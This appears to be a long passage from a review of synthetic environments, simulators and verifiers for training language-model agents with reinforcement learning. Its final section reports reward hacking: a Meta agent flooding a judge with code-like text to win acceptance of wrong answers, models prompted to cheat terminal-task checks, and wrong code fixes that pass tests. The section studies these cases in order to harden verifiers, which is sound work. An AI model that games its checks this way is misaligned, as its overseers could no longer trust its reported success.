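Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to code giving more consistent responses than a language model does. Another of their experiments suggests that much of it may come from better rewards, since a coded environment leaves a record that a judge can check. When they trained agents in the coded environments with a judge that received only the rollout, without the database comparison, the 14-billion-parameter agent scored 65.4 on BFCLv3, 31.0 on τ²-bench and 10.6 on MCP-Universe, about the same as the agent trained in the simulation. Results for the smaller agents were mixed. Using the verification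 code without a judge was also clearly worse than combining the two.

The gains were mostly on easier problems. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on tasks that required few tool calls, but by only 1.1 on those that required many.

Training on EnvScaler, a rival collection of 191 coded environments, led to higher scores on τ²-bench, with 39.4 for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it cut that model's BFCLv3 score from 53.8 to 36.8. EnvScaler starts from existing task sets, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these overlap with τ²-bench.

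### Tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check

A useful task should challenge the agent but have an answer that is easy to check. In a report on its V3.2 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget for the second day depends on the price of the hotel, with looser rules for cheaper hotels. If the hotel costs at least 800 yuan, the two meals together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4 stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.

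If the city had 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions, there would be 10 × 20 × 19 × 10 = 38,000 possible plans for that day alone. A program can check any one of them with only a few comparisons.

An agent generates these tasks and their environments. It collects data from the internet, stores the data in a database and writes tools for accessing it. It then proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving function can use only the tools and ordinary calculations, so if it succeeds, the tools are sufficient for the task. If its solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the functions. Once the solution passes, the agent makes the task harder step by step, updating both functions and adding tools where necessary.

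DeepSeek then kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. The procedure avoids most impossible tasks. But the same agent writes the request, the solution function and the check function, so it could misread its request the same way in both functions.

DeepSeek's summary mentions more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but most of the prompts use real tools and do not belong to those environments. About 50,000 are search questions, which a model wrote after exploring a subject on the web. Another 25,000 are coding tasks from real projects on GitHub. An agent prepared a working copy of each project, and DeepSeek accepted the copy only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no other tests.

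To find out how hard the fully generated tasks were, DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of them. V3.2-Exp, the model that had generated the tasks, solved 12% on the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and GPT-5 62%. A model can therefore generate tasks it usually fails, evidently because adding difficulty in small steps, with a working solution at each one, is easier than solving the finished task from scratch.

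The company also trained an early version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on these generated tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, another test with real tools. V3.2-Exp, which had reinforcement learning only on search and code, showed no improvement on the same tests. Training in the generated environments therefore produced gains that training in the real search and coding environments didn't, even though the generated environments supplied only about 5% of the prompts in the full collection.

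DeepSeek did not release the environments. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* notes that the developers of Qwen3, Kimi K2 and other leading open models also report relying heavily on synthetic data for agents, but publish neither the data nor a detailed method. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how much of these models' ability comes from synthetic data.

### Longer tasks and missing information

Another way to control difficulty is to plan the solution before writing the request. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts with written descriptions of a set of tools. A language model writes the code for the tools and identifies which tool's output could serve as another's input. These links form a network, and random walks through it produce sequences of tools. The system merges sequences to create tasks with several goals, removes redundant steps and adds steps that require reasoning,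 such as adding up prices. A model then writes a request that the resulting plan would fulfil.

AutoForge executes the plan to obtain the correct final state of the database. An agent receives a reward of 1 if its final state matches this one and 0 otherwise, so it can succeed without following the plan.

A language model also plays the customer, and its mistakes can make a task impossible. If it gives the wrong order number, for instance, the agent may fail despite acting correctly. Another model looks for such mistakes, and the system excludes the affected rollouts from training. Without this step, the agent's reward began to fall late in training.

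Cai and colleagues also changed how GRPO calculates the advantage. They still subtract the average reward for the same task, but divide by the standard deviation of rewards across all tasks in the environment. If one of eight attempts at a task succeeds, that attempt normally gets an advantage of 2.65. If the standard deviation for the whole environment is 0.5, it gets (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.5 = 1.75 instead. This limits the effect of a single unusual result, including a wrong one.

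A 30-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate successful rollouts and then trained with this method on 1,078 tasks in ten environments. Its τ²-bench score rose from 58.8 to 74.8 in the retail section and from 26.3 to 76.3 in telecom, but only from 58 to 62 in airline. The telecom score rose to 90.4 when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer in the test, so mistakes by simulated customers can distort test results as well as training.

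SynthAgent, the system in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, makes tasks harder by leaving out information. A model first invents a task for a fictional person with a background and job, along with about four tools, and writes out every step. If an agent received this description, all its rollouts would follow the same steps and earn nearly the same reward, so GRPO would get little training signal. The model therefore rewrites the description as a vague request, such as to fix a checkout service that keeps returning errors. A simulated user has the missing details, for example that a new version has just gone live, and reveals them only if the agent asks.

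Leaving out details made a large difference to an 8-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench:

| Training data | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Also tool tasks with all details given | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| Also tool tasks with details left out | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 |

Training on the fully described tasks added almost nothing, but those agents also had no simulated user to talk to, and τ²-bench consists of conversations with one. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of uncertainty from the benefit of practice in asking questions.

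SynthAgent uses a language model to make up tool responses instead of running the tools as code. The same call could therefore get different answers in different rollouts, making the rewards hard to compare. To prevent this, the system keeps a list of earlier calls and responses for each task, and the model reuses a response when an equivalent call appears. The lists average about 30 entries, so they fit into the prompt. In a smaller test with 5,000 tasks, a 235-billion-parameter model was no better as the tool simulator than a 30-billion-parameter one.

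### Broken tasks, sameness and the choice of generator

Code that runs can still contain errors. Two language models inspected 100 of the Agent World Model environments and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs, but the two models judged 14% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete.

Each of the three Qwen3 models went through training without ever solving 24% to 28% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but if the bug reports are accurate, up to about half of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible.

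An impossible task wastes computation if all 16 of its rollouts score 0. It can also mislead the agent if the judge gives one of them 0.1 for partial completion. The advantage is divided by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to that reward, so the rollout's advantage is √15 ≈ 3.87, the same as for a full reward of 1.

Trivial tasks are easier to detect than a lack of variety, because the agent solves trivial tasks every time, while each task in a repetitive set may look fine by itself. Training a 4-billion-parameter model in only ten of the Agent World Model environments made it considerably worse on the outside tests. Training in 100 environments improved it substantially, and training in 526 improved it further. AutoForge got good results from ten environments, but it had about 108 tasks for each, compared with about six in Agent World Model's training set, and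 it used a larger model that had first learned by imitation.

The 1,000 environments are diverse by standard measures. Their descriptions stay about as different from one another as the collection grows, and no function appears in two of them. But they all assume that the user has already logged in and that the agent should always carry out the request, and adding more environments of the same kind wouldn't correct this. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8 after training, probably because the reward encouraged tool use and penalised refusals. Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent that acts too readily could access data without permission or make changes that can't be undone.

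The generator's ability affects quality more than variety. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters, the environments were about as varied, but only 77% of their code ran successfully and every environment they inspected had a bug. The researchers did not train agents in these environments, so the effect on learning is unknown.

The model that writes the tasks doesn't have to be stronger than the model being trained if running code can determine the right answer, as in Absolute Zero and largely in DeepSeek's pipeline. Agent World Model depends more on a strong outside model, because GPT-5 writes the environments and decides whether the agent has succeeded.

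## Can a language model stand in for the environment?

Training in Agent World Model's coded environments worked better than training on responses that GPT-5 made up. But code only works when someone can write down the environment's rules. No ordinary program reproduces everything a search engine might return, and outsiders can't copy a company's private software. For such cases, researchers use a text world model, in which a language model predicts each observation and often also decides whether the agent has succeeded.

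*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys ways to build a language model that simulates an environment. The simplest is to prompt an ordinary language model, which then has to rely on what it has already learned about the website or program. The alternative is to train a model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Some models predict the whole next observation, which suits text games, while others predict only the change, which suits web pages because a page can run to thousands of tokens and a click alters only a handful of elements. Simulators of closed text games stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded rollouts, but a simulator of an online shop was still improving at 70,000 and one for general tool use was still improving at 160,000.

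### How small errors add up

Agents practised in learned simulators long before language models existed, and researchers have long known that errors in them compound. The simulator bases each prediction on its own earlier ones, so a wrong page at step 3 can make every later page wrong too. If it makes an error with probability ε at each step, independently, the chance that a rollout of T steps contains no error is

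(1 − ε)^T

If a language model predicts each step with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, the chance that every step is correct is 86% over 15 steps and 61% over 50. With 90% accuracy, the chance is 21% over 15 steps and about 0.5% over 50.

The number of wrong observations grows faster than the length of the rollout, because an early error can affect more steps in a longer rollout. If every observation after the first error is also wrong, a simulator with 99% accuracy produces on average about 0.5 wrong observations in a 10-step rollout and about 2 in a 20-step one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number. This assumption is pessimistic, since an error such as an invented delivery date may never matter to the agent. But the pattern also appears in tests. In one that Li and colleagues describe, language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time,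 but rarely exceeded 65% when they had to get a whole procedure right.

Another problem develops during training. Recorded data cover the pages that earlier agents visited. As the policy changes, it tries unrecorded actions, and the simulator has to predict their effects without data. The survey calls this hallucination drift. It is a form of distribution drift, the growing mismatch between the data an agent trains on and the situations it meets in the real environment.

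Some systems counter this by updating the simulator with fresh data while the policy trains, though little evidence supports this approach outside web agents. Others give the simulator a written record. The simulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) keeps the state of the session in a workspace and has to read it before predicting what an action changes. If it has to invent content that the real environment would have contained, it records that content as uncertain.

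### DreamGym

Chen and colleagues built their system, DreamGym, around a fairly small simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They argue that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic as long as it is varied, informative and consistent about cause and effect. The simulator therefore writes a clean list of a web page's elements instead of the page's raw code.

Before each prediction, the system retrieves the most similar past transitions from a memory and adds them to the prompt, along with the task and the rollout so far. The simulator then writes out reasoning about what the action should do, followed by the next state and the reward. The reward is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step. To teach the simulator this reasoning, the researchers had a language model explain each transition in a set of real recordings, then trained the simulator to produce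 both the explanation and the state that followed.

One of the paper's example tasks is to find the message Jack wrote with the first commit of April 2023 (a commit is a saved change to a software project). When the agent opens the list of commits and clicks the entry for 2 April, the simulator shows a page with the message "Add API migration notes". The simulator invented this message, so the correct answer is whatever the simulator wrote, and every later page has to agree with that message.

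The memory starts with real transitions and grows as the agent practises in the simulator. This keeps the retrieved examples close to what the current policy does, but presumably also lets the simulator retrieve its own earlier mistakes as evidence.

DreamGym also generates new tasks, as variations on those that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It measures the value of a task τ by the variance of the rewards r₁ to r_n from n rollouts:

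V(τ) = (1/n) × Σ (r_i − r̄)²

where r̄ is the average reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this equals r̄(1 − r̄), so tasks that the agent solves half of the time count most. These rewards come from the simulator, so an easy task that it grades inconsistently will also appear to be moderately difficult.

Chen and colleagues tested DreamGym on WebShop, an online shopping task, on the household chores of ALFWorld, and on WebArena-Lite, which has realistic copies of websites. These are the success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO as the reinforcement learning method:

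| Training | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 20,000 | 32.9 | 71.8 | 7.3 |
| Real environment | 80,000 | 66.1 | 79.8 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym | 0 | 68.3 | 71.0 | 12.7 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.1 | 82.4 | 11.2 |

Simulated practice roughly matched real practice on WebShop but fell well short on ALFWorld, where it only matched imitation. The paper's other combinations of model and algorithm show a similar pattern. In six comparisons on each test, DreamGym beat real practice twice on WebShop and never on ALFWorld. Simulated practice followed by 5,000 real transitions beat training on 80,000 real ones in nine of the twelve comparisons.

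The zero in the table counts only transitions collected while the agent was training. The simulator had already learned from recorded real transitions, which were also in its memory from the start. In a separate experiment, agents scored above 50% on WebShop with a simulator trained on 10,000 recorded steps, and the researchers tested up to 40,000. Many of these recordings are public, so reusing them takes little effort, but in an environment that nobody has recorded, someone would have to collect the transitions first.

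The WebArena results are also reported inconsistently. Even in the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, the text gives success rates above 30% for DreamGym's agents, while the table gives 9.1% to 14.5%. The abstract's claim of beating all baselines by over 30% fits the table if it refers to relative gains, the smallest of which is 37%. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test of 165 tasks, in which case the 12.7% and 6.1% in the table above correspond to 21 and 10 tasks.

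### Is the point to save money?

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues for simulators on the usual grounds that real actions take too much time or money. An agent that does machine learning research, for instance, may wait days for a model to finish training. Long delays also destabilise learning, because the policy may have changed a great deal by the time a reward arrives. Yang proposes that agents practise mostly in a world model and occasionally act in the real world, with the resulting data improving both the agent and the world model.

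*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues for simulating environments that already exist mainly because simulation gives more control, and explicitly rejects cost reduction as the reason. A simulator can be set to return errors or incomplete results, or to report a full disk, so an agent gets much more practice with situations that are rare in real use. It can also imitate systems where an agent's actions would be irreversible or that outsiders can't access.

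The Qwen team trained its two simulators on more than 10 million recorded trajectories in seven domains, including terminals, software projects, web search and Android phones. It ran its own servers and virtual machines to collect much of this data. On the team's test, a judge model compared predicted observations with real ones and scored them from 0 to 100. The larger simulator scored 58.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. The best score in web search was only 37.8, because predicting search results depends on facts that change all the time.

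The simulator did provide useful practice. In one experiment, the team used it to create 4,000 practice environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent platform that the simulator had not been trained on. Practising in them raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without simulator training, acted as the simulator instead, the agent reached only 66.7 and 47.8.

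Control made a large difference when agents learned to use software tools. These are scores in per cent on two tests with real applications:

| Test | Before | Plain simulation | Controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

In the controlled version, the simulator received instructions to inject errors and withhold intermediate results. The instructions also specified response formats and the final state the task required, based on rollouts that had succeeded in the real tools. The report attributes the poor results of plain simulation to a lack of such grounding, so the gain may come partly from a better-informed simulator. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of harder situations.

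For web search, the team had the simulator invent worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market with real brands and fictional phone models. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. It also can't mistake a simulated fact for a real one later. The simulator included only partial information in the search results, which forced the agent to open the pages.

Training in the simulator raised the agent's score on WideSearch, a real search test, from 34.0 to 50.3, while training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6. The agent trained in the simulator went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the other dropped to 1.5, apparently because real search results often contained enough information already. The two agents can't have practised on the same questions, because a live search engine wouldn't return information about invented phones. The difference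 of almost 5 points could therefore come from the questions as well as from the simulator.

This kind of practice may not require a language model. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes fictional worlds generated from fixed rules, with articles written from templates. Agents that learned to search these worlds also improved on real questions that require combining several sources, and they often did better on newer tests than agents trained on real data.

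### Mixing real and simulated practice

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) made a much more detailed comparison in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with GRPO, using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. Real feedback came from WebShop's own program, a practice shop with 1,000 products, and simulated feedback came from a text world model released with *From Word to World* (2025). An attempt counted as a success only if the purchase met every requirement, including options such as size and color.

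The table shows success rates in per cent on 200 test tasks after different numbers of updates. All tests took place in the real shop.

| Feedback during training | 90 updates | 120 updates | 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.0 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| Simulated only | 41.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| Random half real throughout | 53.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| 75 updates real, then simulated | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
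| 75 updates simulated, then real | 59.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| 30 updates real, then a decreasing share | 57.5 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| 30 updates real, then an increasing share | 62.5 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| 30 updates real, then a random half | 59.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |

The best mixture finished 5 points above real feedback alone and 12 above simulation alone. However, 5 points is only ten tasks, each schedule ran once, and the best mixture had been at 52.5% just 30 updates before the end. All three mixtures that started with real feedback finished above real feedback alone, which is more convincing than the best mixture's 5-point lead.

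These mixtures used real feedback for 1,440 groups of attempts, 40% fewer than the 2,400 in the run with only real feedback. But that run had already reached 66.0% at update 90, after 1,440 groups. With the same amount of real practice, the best mixture was therefore ahead by 2.5 points, or five tasks, so simulation helped here but didn't replace much real practice.

An agent trained first in the simulator and then in the real shop, the order DreamGym uses, had half as much real practice as an agent trained on real feedback alone and scored within a point of it. The reverse order did worse, probably because the agent spent the second half of its training adapting to the simulator.

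A simulator can be wrong about the pages it shows or about the final verdict. To compare these errors, Mao and colleagues took 512 simulated attempts and repeated their actions in the real shop. In 456 of them, the real shop offered different things to click than the simulator had, but only 11 verdicts changed. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that a simulator can be unrealistic and still useful.

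Correct verdicts alone sometimes improved training. Starting from the same policy, 30 more updates with simulated pages led to 60.0% success with real verdicts and 51.0% with simulated ones. In another experiment, half of the groups received real verdicts during the second half of training. This agent finished at 54.0%, slightly below the one with only simulated feedback. An agent that had both real pages and real verdicts for half of its groups reached 63.5%. Realistic pages therefore seem to matter too, perhaps because an agent has to learn how the real shop responds to its clicks.

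### When the simulator rewards a failure

In one task, the agent had to buy a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood, priced under $20. In several attempts, it bought a suitable meat rub. In another, it ended up on the page of a children's protein shake, which the simulator listed at $100 in packs of 8 and 16 fluid ounces. The agent still clicked "3.5 ounce" twice and bought the shake. The simulator marked the purchase as a success, but the real shop rejected it.

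This is a false success, and under GRPO it affects the whole group. Take the earlier example of a group with two real successes in eight attempts, and suppose that the simulator also marks one of the six failures as a success. The mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.484. The advantages change as follows:

| Attempt | Correct rewards | With one false success |
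|---|---|---|
| Each of the two real successes | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The false success | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Each of the other five failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

Training now encourages the failed attempt as much as the two real successes, and encourages those two less than it should. (The study's software weights attempts by their number of actions and divides by *G* − 1 in the standard deviation, so its numbers differ slightly.) The effect is stronger if all eight attempts fail. With correct rewards, the agent would learn nothing from this group, but if one failure is wrongly marked as a success, it gets an advantage of +2.65.

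By contrast, if the simulator marks all eight failures as successes, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, just as with correct rewards. This happened in a task about buying women's shorts, where eight wrong verdicts did not affect the update. In three tasks from Agent World Model, a judge model and the environment's code disagreed about 1,147 of 1,152 attempts, yet in 139 of 144 groups both gave every attempt an advantage of zero.

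Most of the simulator's errors in WebShop affected learning. Mao and colleagues replayed 9,216 attempts from nine stages of different training runs in the real shop. The simulator had misjudged 4.4% to 14.0% of them, depending on the stage. Of the 434 groups with at least one error, 422 had wrong advantages as a result.

False successes also became more common as the agent trained in the simulator. There were 37 per 1,024 attempts after 30 updates, 118 after 60 and 131 after 75, while wrongly rejected purchases stayed between 8 and 12. An agent that completes more purchases has more chances to produce a false success, but this probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Between updates 30 and 60, the agent's success rate on the real test tasks rose about 1.6 times, from 29.5% to 48.5%, while false successes more than tripled. The simulator didn't change, so the agent must have moved towards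 behavior that the simulator misjudges.

The direction of the errors depends on the environment. In a set of ALFWorld attempts, the simulator wrongly rejected 97 and wrongly accepted 45, so an agent there would more often miss a reward for good behavior than receive one for bad behavior.

### Correcting a biased simulator

More practice in the same simulator doesn't necessarily fix these errors. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, analysed this for agents that write and run machine learning experiments. They split a simulated reward for a rollout τ into the true reward and two kinds of error:

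simulated reward(τ) = true reward(τ) + b(τ) + ξ(τ)

The bias b is the part that would remain if the simulator graded the same rollout many times and averaged the results. The noise ξ averages out to zero. If B is the largest possible bias and σ the largest standard deviation of the noise, then under some standard assumptions

J* − J_T ≤ ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

J* is the best achievable average reward, J_T is the agent's expected reward after T updates, and O(…) means "at most proportional to". ε(T) is the shortfall that training would have even with correct rewards. Smaller updates reduce the effect of the noise, but neither smaller updates nor more of them reduce the bias term.

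The actual damage can be smaller than this upper limit. If the simulator adds 0.1 to every reward, GRPO removes the 0.1 when it subtracts the group average, and the agent learns as if the rewards were correct. Bias is harmful when it differs between attempts at the same task, as in the protein shake example.

To reduce both errors, Yang and colleagues run about 10% of the groups in the real environment. They use these groups to fit a rising curve that converts simulated scores into estimates of true ones, and they refit it throughout training. Groups with real scores also get more weight in the agent's updates, especially while the converted scores are still inaccurate. If the simulator is useless for a task, the agent therefore learns mainly from real results. Training ran three to four times as fast as with real execution only, and the agents performed better than those trained in the standard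 way.

Under GRPO, the conversion can move an attempt from above average to below it, even when the order of the attempts stays the same. Suppose three attempts have simulated scores of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the curve lowers 0.8 to 0.2. The average falls only from 0.6 to 0.4, so the middle attempt is now below it. That is right if the attempt deserved 0.2, but the curve lowers every 0.8 to 0.2, including the scores of good attempts.

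### Choosing what to check

Yang and colleagues don't choose the groups for real execution by their likely errors. Mao and colleagues tried to find the groups where a check would make the most difference. Their method checks four of the 16 groups in each update:

1. A simple classifier, which looks only at the words and word pairs in an attempt, estimates the probability that it would succeed in the real shop.
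2. For each group, the system uses these probabilities to draw 128 sets of possible true outcomes.
3. It calculates the advantages for each set and measures how far they are, on average, from the advantages under the simulator's verdicts.
4. It takes the four groups with the largest average difference, replays their actions in the real shop and corrects their rewards. The other 12 groups keep their simulated rewards.

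For a group G of K attempts and M = 128 draws, the score in step 3 is

q(G) = (1 ÷ MK) × Σ_m Σ_i |A_i(ỹ⁽ᵐ⁾) − A_i(y)|

where y contains the simulator's verdicts, ỹ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th set of possible outcomes and A_i is the advantage of attempt i.

The group where a check is expected to change the advantages most may not be the one with the most likely errors. Suppose the simulator marks all eight attempts in a group as successes, but each has only a 2% chance of having succeeded. Nearly every verdict is probably wrong, yet there is an 85% chance that all eight attempts failed, in which case correcting the verdicts would leave the advantages unchanged. The expected change in the advantages is about 0.10. In another group, the simulator reports two successes and six failures, and only one verdict is doubtful, a success with a 50% chance of being real. The expected change for this group is about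 0.26, so it is the better one to check.

The researchers tested the method on an agent that had already trained for 75 updates in the simulator, and continued for 45 more. The table shows success rates in per cent on the 200 test tasks and on 500 others:

| Groups to check | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5 | 55.0 |
| Largest spread of simulated rewards | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Most likely errors | 59.5 | 58.2 |
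| Largest expected change in advantages | 61.0 | 62.0 |

The new method beat random checks by 7.5 points on the 200 tasks and 7 points on the 500. These gaps probably overstate the benefit, because the random run seems to have been unlucky. When random checks covered only half as many groups, the agent reached 62.0%, better than random checks with the full number or the new method with either number. When agents started from scratch, with three runs per method, the average gain was 2.5 to 3 points.

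The researchers had also reserved 500 tasks for one comparison that they fixed in advance. When they combined their method with the corrections from Yang and colleagues, the agent solved 332 tasks, compared with 322 for random checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30).

The classifier also depends on actions in the real shop, because it learned from 13,248 attempts that the researchers had replayed there. These replays took up to 99,197 actions, compared with 11,455 for the random checks in the 45-update experiment. Reusing the classifier for many training runs lowers the number of replay actions per run. A smaller version that learned from 1,024 attempts needed at most 7,686 actions, and in its one run from scratch it led to slightly better results than the full version.

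## What happens when the agent finds faults in the checks that score it?

In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through a flaw in the reward or the check, without doing the intended task. Training encouraged this when the simulator accepted a protein shake as a meat product, when walking in circles earned rewards, and when NetHack's Oracle check was faulty. Checks that run as code are more consistent than a simulator, but they also have gaps.

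### Why training finds what testing misses

Developers usually test a verifier on some correct solutions and some obvious mistakes, but training runs it on far more attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 happens to hit a flaw, someone who reads 100 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it, while a training run with 100,000 attempts will hit it about ten times. GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes, so each hit makes the next one more likely.

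*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict this process. It starts from how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much reward the behaviour earns compared with the alternatives. In the standard form of the equation, a behaviour that appears in a share p of attempts spreads at the rate

dp/dt = k × s × p(1 − p)

where s is its average advantage over the other behaviours and k depends on the training set-up. If s stays constant, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) rises by the same amount with every update. An exploit that starts in 1 of 10,000 attempts therefore takes only about twice as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in 1 of 100. Rarity gives little protection once the agent has found the flaw. With the constant fitted on a single run, a related equation predicted gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well (the correlation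 was 0.79).

Producing tasks by the thousand makes the problem worse, because every task needs its own check and nobody has time to read all the checks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a careful review in which engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test for coding agents. At that rate, about 33 minutes for each task in the collection, the 10,000 tasks of Agent World Model would take about 5,500 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. Even after the repairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a way to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks with a wrong solution.

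### What the audits found

The largest of these audits, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,860 tasks from five collections for agents that work in a computer terminal. The researchers told three leading models to look for ways to cheat, but didn't show them the code for the checks. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%, according to a language-model judge whose verdicts people spot-checked. The rate was 53% in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test that human contributors wrote. The overall figure combines checks written by people with checks written by models, so it doesn't show which are weaker.

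Rajan examined fewer tasks but relied less on a judge. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix a reported bug in a real software project, and tests from the project's own developers decide whether it succeeded. A language model tried to write wrong fixes that pass these tests. Rajan then ran every passing fix alongside the known correct one on a range of inputs, and counted a task as exploitable if the results differed. These are the rates for 49 tasks:

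| Attacker | Tests accept a fix that behaves differently | It differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first two attackers saw up to 30 lines of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not see. The last column is also safer to rely on, since a valid fix can behave differently on some unusual input. But the tests were the same in all three rows, so an exploit rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a later model may be able to exploit tests that look sound today.

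R2E-Gym is a training collection that combines developers' tests with model-written ones. Of the 16 R2E-Gym tasks that Rajan could assess, between 2 and 4 were exploitable. This sample is too small to compare the two kinds of test.

Attacks show which wrong solutions a test accepts, but ordinary agents may seldom exploit this. Rajan therefore also checked rollouts that real training projects had used as data because they passed their tests. One set came from SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into real software and relies on the software's existing tests. Of 873 passing rollouts, 19.4% gave a different result from the correct fix on a case in the task description. A language model reviewed these differences and classed most as harmless or unclear, leaving 6.9% of the 873 rollouts as wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in training data from R2E-Gym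 and 2.3% in a newer collection from Nvidia. No person labelled these cases, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a few per cent of the passing rollouts in this kind of data are failures.

### Repairs that reject the right answer

Having a language model write more tests can introduce new faults. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests that would block the known exploits, then ran them on the correct fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of what the project's documentation described.

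Adding tests like these can do more harm than leaving the gap they were meant to close. If a test rejects every solution, the agent learns nothing from the task. If it rejects the correct solution but accepts a wrong one, training discourages the right behaviour. Human-written tests can also reject correct solutions. In an OpenAI audit that Rajan cites, at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that did so.

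A language-model judge didn't catch the bad repairs reliably. When it reported that a new test would block an exploit, running the test confirmed this in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled. In the cleanest comparison, the judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

### The agent that confused its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes an agent that found a gap in its verifier during training. The tasks are set in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. People wrote the tasks and the reference actions that solve them. The verifier compares the agent's actions with the reference actions, using code to check exact details such as an email's identifier and a language model to check free text.

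In search tasks, the agent only has to send the user one correct answer, so the reward depends heavily on how a language model judges a single message. During reinforcement learning, the agent began filling these messages with increasingly complicated code-like text, which overwhelmed the language model judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers added a second check on the message's style, identical for every task, and the agent stopped exploiting the judge in later experiments.

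The verifier otherwise appears very accurate. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 rollouts, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. But the 98% figure may not hold for an agent that has trained against the verifier, so researchers need to measure accuracy again during training.

### How much harm do ordinary gaps do?

Most wrong answers that pass a test are unintentional errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of rewarding them in training, in an experiment whose main predictions were registered in advance. The tasks were 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One group of models trained on the original human-written tests, about three per exercise, and the other trained on about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters),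 the five random seeds and the 400 GRPO updates.

The original tests accepted many wrong programs. On the exercises that a preliminary audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Yet on exercises outside the training set, models trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the original tests. The statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Results for two other small models were within the same margin.

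This null result is real but limited. Training improved scores on new exercises by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a substantial part of the benefit. The larger set of tests also had faults. Zhang checked all 2,821 falsely rewarded attempts and found that only 47.6% contained code that was definitely wrong. Many of the rest failed because of problems with the additional tests.

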